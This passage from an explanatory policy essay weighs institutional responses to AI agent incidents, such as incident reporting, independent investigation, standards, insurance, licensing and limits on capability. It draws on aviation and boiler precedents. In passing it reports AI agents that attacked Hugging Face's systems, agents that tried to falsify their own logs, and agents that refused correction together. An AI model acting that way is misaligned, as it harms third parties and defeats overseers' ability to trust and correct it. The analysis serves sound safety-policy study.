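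The contributors' examples are less convincing as evidence about agents, because few involve an agent that went wrong while working for its owner. Most of the incidents they describe involve sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encouraged vulnerable people's harmful beliefs, or criminals who used AI for cyberattacks.

Hindsight also makes neglect look more obvious than it was. The check that would have stopped a fraud is easy to name afterward, but the firm with the invoice agent has to choose in advance from dozens of possible checks, each of which costs money or delays honest payments. Even familiar security measures may be hard to apply to AI, as the low tractability ratings for access control suggest. A method that would have stopped the last attack also may not stop an attacker who adapts to it.

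A vendor could measure how many serious failures come from neglecting established safeguards by turning those safeguards on for a random half of its customers, while everyone keeps the same model. If serious failures nearly disappeared in that half, neglect would be the main explanation. If they fell by only a third, preventing most of them would require something new. The vendor would also have to count the legitimate tasks that the safeguards blocked, since customers may have had good reason to leave the safeguards off.

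### One problem behind the others

The most ambitious explanation is that most failures come from agents with the wrong goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a member of the Singapore steering committee, made an influential case for treating goals as the central problem. He argues that researchers made a basic mistake by designing machines to pursue fixed objectives, because people can't specify everything they care about. He proposes that machines should instead be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them.

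The International AI Safety Report describes two ways a model can acquire the wrong goal. Developers may reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. For example, a firm might rate its invoice agent by the number of invoices it closes. Or the model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

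On this view, the seven dimensions are mostly symptoms of the same problem, which is that the agent doesn't care about the firm's interests. An agent that did would question a sudden change of bank details, keep a colleague's sick note private, ask before exceeding its limits and refuse to join a price-fixing cartel. Training experiments offer this view some support. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to give principled advice, it behaved better in situations very different from the training. Other experiments have found that narrow bad habits can also spread beyond the training.

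An agent with good intentions can still make mistakes. It can want to pay the right amount but misread a smudged scan, or want to protect the firm but believe a perfect forgery. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor but easier to scam. Agrawal and colleagues proved that two agents can each accept correction when alone but refuse it together. The International AI Safety Report lists an agent's abilities and the access people give it as conditions for loss of control, separate from the agent's goals.

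The explanation can also become true by definition. In the same report, a system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Nobody intends an agent to misread invoices, so under a loose reading of that definition, almost every failure would count as misalignment. Testing the explanation requires separating what an agent is trying to do from how well it does it.

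Researchers could then improve an agent's alignment through training, without changing its tools, permissions or safeguards, and measure the other six dimensions on tasks unlike those used in training. If all six improved, and the gains held against attackers who adapted to the new agent, the case for a single root cause would be much stronger. The case would be much weaker if the agent became more honest but still paid as many forged invoices as before.

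## What institutions could do, with precedents from older technologies

People's decisions contributed to the agent incidents of 2026, and institutions can influence such decisions. Steam boilers and aircraft killed many people before engineers fully understood why they failed. Governments, insurers and engineering societies responded by collecting reports of mistakes, investigating accidents independently, writing technical standards and making somebody pay for the damage. All four responses exist for AI agents in late 2026, but most are voluntary. Licensing and limits on the pace of development would go further, but the United States has no federal law requiring either.

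### Reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove the names, add the report to a public database and send out an alert if the hazard is urgent. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional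 violations that people report within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has received over two million reports.

Aviation also has compulsory reporting. Even if nobody is hurt, American aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of certain events, including a flight control failure, a fire in flight, or more than $25,000 in damage to other people's property.

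AI laws have a much higher threshold for disclosure than aviation rules do. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The property threshold is 40,000 times aviation's. An agent would have to pay about 240,000 forged invoices of $4,200 each to reach it. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was therefore voluntary.

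California's law also covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A lawyer might argue that the second category fits agents that tried to falsify their own logs, but would still have to show that the deception materially raised that risk. Companies must report these incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027.

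Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, says the version that passed there would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. The governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that companies will report only the most serious incidents under both laws.

Aviation's confidential reporting system would be hard to copy for AI agents. A pilot who makes a mistake usually notices it, shares the danger with the passengers and gains legal protection by reporting it. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed, and the company that holds the records may lose customers if it reports the mistake. A system for agents would therefore need reports from employees, customers and victims as well as from companies. Employees would need protection from their employer, not just from the regulator, and California's law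 gives some of them this protection.

A government could easily afford to review the extra reports that a lower threshold would bring. If companies had to report 30,000 episodes a year, roughly the scale that Mills described in September, and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time analysts. A harder problem is that a company with a duty to report whatever it finds has a reason not to look. The law would therefore also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, which would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of OpenAI's.

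### Who investigates, and on whose terms

The United States created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967. In 1975 it separated the Board from the Department of Transportation so that investigators could criticise the department's regulators. The Board can demand records and testimony, take charge of wreckage and publish its findings. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts because they know the aircraft best, but their lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the Board writes the conclusions. It looks for causes rather than blame, and nobody can use its finding of probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An investigation usually takes one to two years.

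OpenAI first agreed to have METR's investigators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or the company's planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, and the table compares this with what Wijk and colleagues had.

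| What METR wants for investigators | What they had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
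| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An accident board has less reason to worry about this because an airline can't refuse to let it in.

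The third visit shows why scope matters. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, although it didn't have to cooperate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

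Anthropic has promised METR wider access for the inquiry into its own four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed an Anthropic report under the earlier terms, the company had a veto but removed nothing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but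 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The two reviews covered different subjects, but the contrast suggests that investigators with deeper access may be able to publish a smaller share of what they see, because they see more commercial secrets.

Aviation investigations can also involve trade secrets, but the US National Transportation Safety Board decides, after hearing the company's objections, whether public safety justifies revealing them. An AI company's secrets may be more useful to competitors, because a report on how training produced a behaviour might help a rival train a stronger model, while a rival manufacturer learns little from a report about a cracked bolt. Investigators can't repeat a crash, but researchers can rerun a model from any point in its transcript, which makes agents easier to investigate than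 aircraft in that respect.

Independence can be hard to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess or own shares in it. Besides METR, it names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses, so its conclusions will need more outside checking than METR's.

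Some officials can already compel AI companies to provide information. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. But prosecutors look for breaches of the law, and employees may tell them less than they would tell an investigator who can't punish anyone. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal for a permanent federal body.

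In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had a weak legal basis and couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. The board found in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were studying hacks of American telephone companies. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish, but it would have to recruit from a small number of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies under investigation.

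### A code for boilers and principles for agents

In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and other states wrote different rules, so a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a common code, which it published in 1915. States and cities then made the code law and sent inspectors to enforce it.

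The code worked because it turned safety into measurements. For the shell of a boiler, it set the highest permitted pressure as

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam relative to the plate, R the radius of the boiler and F a safety factor of 5. Take steel that fails at 55,000 pounds per square inch, in a plate half an inch thick, with a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches. The limit is then about 147 pounds per square inch. Two inspectors who measured the same boiler would get the same answer.

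In 1838, Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers but gave the inspectors no technical standard to measure them against, and boilers kept exploding. A new law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers. The historian John Burke credits it with a large fall in deaths from explosions.

Standards for agents are closer to the 1838 US steamboat law than to the 1915 boiler code. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on agent standards, which includes work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they have permission to do. NIST can't force companies to follow its guidance. Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that people approve an agent's action when the stakes are high, when the action can't be reversed, when the agent behaves unusually, or when the user has set a limit. For an agent that pays invoices,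 these might be a payment above €5,000, a transfer abroad, a bill ten times the supplier's usual amount, and any supplier the finance director has put on a list.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus compares such frameworks with what developers do and derives ten principles. It finds that practices borrowed from ordinary security engineering are the most mature, while many problems with groups of agents and the outside tools they use remain open. It doesn't grade each principle, so the last column below is an interpretation of its evidence.

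| Principle | What it requires | State of practice in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs | Well developed, including sandboxes from several companies |
| Traceable identity | Others can verify which agent acted and for whom | Cloud companies sell it, but agents that exist only briefly are hard to identify |
| Auditability | Records let people reconstruct what the agent did | Well developed for one agent, harder across organisations |
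| Validated deployment | Tests match the agent's autonomy and its setting | Few established methods |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks and recovers from them | Testing guides exist, but outside tools remain a weak point |
| Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents don't spread or amplify failures | The least developed |
| Runtime assurance | An agent in use still behaves as it did when people approved it | Early products that look for changes in behaviour |
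| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop and reverse what the agent does | Methods for stopping are mature, methods for reversing are not |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | Many rules require it, but a model's written reasoning may not show the real cause |
| Human oversight | People decide at the points that matter most | Common in products, but reviewers stop paying attention |

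None of the ten principles has a formula like the one for boilers. An auditor can check whether a firm keeps logs or limits its agent's access, but no measurement shows how close the agent is to failure. The principles also apply only to agents that malfunction, or that somebody compromises or misuses. The companion report leaves out agents that pursue the wrong goals while working as their engineers built them. The Hugging Face attack makes that a large omission, although better isolation and monitoring would have helped there too.

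Developers change their models faster than committees write standards. ASME needed about four years to write its first boiler code, while METR assessed three versions of one Anthropic model in five months. A detailed standard for agents could be out of date by the time it is published. A vaguer one would stay current longer but give inspectors less to enforce. One compromise is to keep revising the standard, as ASME has done with the boiler code. States whose laws refer to the latest edition don't have to pass a new law for each revision.

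Incumbents can also use standards against competitors. In 1971, an executive who sat on one of ASME's boiler committees helped draft a question to it about a rival's safety device. His company's salespeople then used the committee's answer to tell customers the device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law in 1982. Large AI developers supply much of the evidence and expertise for agent standards, so the bodies that write them will need members who don't sell agents.

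### Insurers who inspected

In April 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The following year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sent engineers to examine a boiler before insuring it and at intervals afterwards. An owner who ignored their advice could lose coverage. The insurer had its own money at stake. Its engineers also saw thousands of boilers, far more than any single owner did, so they could learn which designs and habits led to explosions.

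A few companies are trying this with AI. AIUC, a start-up that launched in 2025, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Armilla offers cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Many established insurers have instead moved to limit their cover for AI. Since January 2026, those that use standard policy wordings from the data company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. If a firm's agent harms a customer, the firm's ordinary policy may therefore not pay.

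Insurers have good reasons for caution. They set a premium by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size and adding a margin, and for agents the chance is unknown because companies rarely publish how many runs their incident counts cover. Agents are also more likely than boilers to fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €50,000 to forged invoices. It expects to pay €5 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than €6.5 million. But if all the firms use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a fraudster finds one wording that fools it, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and €500 million in a bad one. The average is still €5 million a year, but one bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

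When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers were willing to cover only $60 million per nuclear plant, far less than a serious accident could cost. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. This helped the industry start, but moved part of the risk from the plants' owners to the public. A cap on AI developers' liability would also move some of their risk to the public.

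Liability can encourage care even without insurance. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after the airline's website chatbot gave wrong advice about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A case about an agent would be more complicated, because the firm using it, the vendor and the model's developer could each have contributed to the harm.

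American courts sometimes judge negligence with a rule from a 1947 case about a barge that sank. A company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. Suppose a second check on the firm's 2,000 yearly invoices costs €6,000 and would stop every forgery, each worth €4,200. The check is worth its cost if more than about one invoice in 1,400 is a forgery that the agent would pay. A court can't apply the rule with any confidence unless somebody knows that rate. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, avoids the calculation. It could also drive small developers out of business, while a developer with few assets could simply go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

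### Licences and shutdown orders

Liability applies after harm has occurred, while a licensing requirement can stop a product before anyone uses it. Drug approval is the best-known precedent. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale and very few in the United States.

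In 1962, Congress made drug companies prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs without much improving their quality. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law, and fell in other countries too. The same argument will come up over rules for AI agents, because the harm from a bad product is easier to count than the benefit of one that never appeared.

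By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three broad proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
| --- | --- |
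| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

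Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. A narrower bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these ideas. OpenAI confirms that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it didn't intend to release, so a licence that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Booth notes that no law governs the security of models that companies use internally. A shutdown order would have come too late, because for more than a week neither OpenAI nor the government knew whose agents were attacking. Government evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warning signs in May if they had been able to watch training and testing as well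 as finished products.

Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is enough. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) reports that members of a House subcommittee raised this possibility at a hearing on 2 December. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at the same hearing, Republicans complained that the government doesn't enforce the laws it already has, while Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules. Alabama's subpoena gives some support to the view that existing law is enough. But laws against hacking and fraud mostly apply after an attack, and it is unclear how they treat a company that didn't intend one.

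The parties are not completely divided. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus formed in November are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus wants developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after security incidents, and favours "targeted" rules that don't hold back innovation.

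Licensing tends to favour large companies because they can pay for months of evaluations, while a start-up may run out of money waiting. The regulator would also depend on the big developers for expertise, and some of its staff would hope to work for them later. Exempting small models would reduce the burden, but a well-designed harness can make a small model more dangerous, and a licence for the model alone would not cover the harness.

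### Limits on the pace of capability

Scientists have paused their own research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment rules for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience suggested the experiments were safer than feared.

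The pause lasted only months. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them relied on public money that came with conditions. They had no products to sell, whereas AI developers compete for customers and investors, so each developer has more to lose by stopping alone.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a common limit on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing that level. The limits would change over time. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

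exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compute and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, a little like the thickness of a boiler plate.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. Such a limit could make alignment worse, because OpenAI's own records show that reinforcement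 learning rewarded some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic also supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in development so that safety research can keep up. Verification is the difficult part, because outsiders would have to confirm what a company is training, including models it doesn't release. Companies have accepted some outside checks in principle. Anthropic mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this is much weaker than an agreement to stop when evaluators find a problem.

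Critics of pacing point out that delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a medicine that AI might have helped to find. A shared limit could also protect the current leaders, who would keep their customers while rivals could match them but not overtake them. Competition authorities might object to an agreement between the largest developers to hold back their products, unless a government approved it.

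Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows the risk of fixing limits too early. It held steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament didn't remove the main restrictions until 1896, after lighter petrol cars had made them absurd. A limit on perplexity might become outdated in the same way. Congress could reduce that risk by having the limit expire unless renewed, though the Collingridge dilemma would remain.

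A limit in one country could also move development to another. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A precedent for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate.

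An incident channel, like a hotline, lets two sides talk without limiting their models or weapons, and it is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The government also has to know that an agent was responsible, and OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents to an attack that began on 11 July.

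### Measures with evidence behind them

There is unusually good evidence that inspecting workplaces makes them safer. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar workplaces that the regulator hadn't chosen, and found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Inspecting AI agents could have a much smaller effect, because inspectors would have fewer established rules about known hazards to enforce than workplace inspectors do.

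Most of the evidence that accident investigation improves safety comes from particular hazards. After the TWA crash of 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and crashes of this kind became much rarer among American airlines. Investigations helped to identify the problem, but the device prevented the crashes. It is harder to tell how much confidential reporting contributed to the general improvement in air safety, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same years.

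| Measure | Evidence from older technologies | Main doubt for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection against technical rules | Fewer injuries in a randomised comparison | Few rules are precise enough to inspect |
| Independent investigation | Led to fixes that prevented particular kinds of crash | Companies control access and redactions |
| Confidential reporting | Found specific hazards, but its effect on accident rates is unclear | Nobody may notice the mistake |
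| Insurance with inspection | Plausible, but careful owners may also be likelier to insure | One flaw could cause losses everywhere at once |
| Licensing | Kept thalidomide off the American market, at a disputed cost | Dangerous models may never reach release |
| Limits on pace | Biologists kept to their pause, but it may have prevented no harm | Rivals may not comply, and no good yardstick exists |

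So far, there are only arguments for using the six measures on AI agents, and nobody has shown that any of them has reduced harm. Researchers have better evidence for technical precautions that an institution could require, such as OpenAI's standard harness and the classifier that screens commands in Anthropic's coding agent. This evidence comes from the companies themselves, but a regulator could have outside evaluators repeat the results before it required such precautions in risky tests.

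Governments could also collect evidence as they introduce new rules. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, too few for a randomised trial, but thousands of firms use agents. A state could audit a random half of the firms that let agents make payments and, a year later, compare fraud losses per million payments in the two halves. All the audits would have to cover the same precautions, and firms in both halves would have to count their payments.
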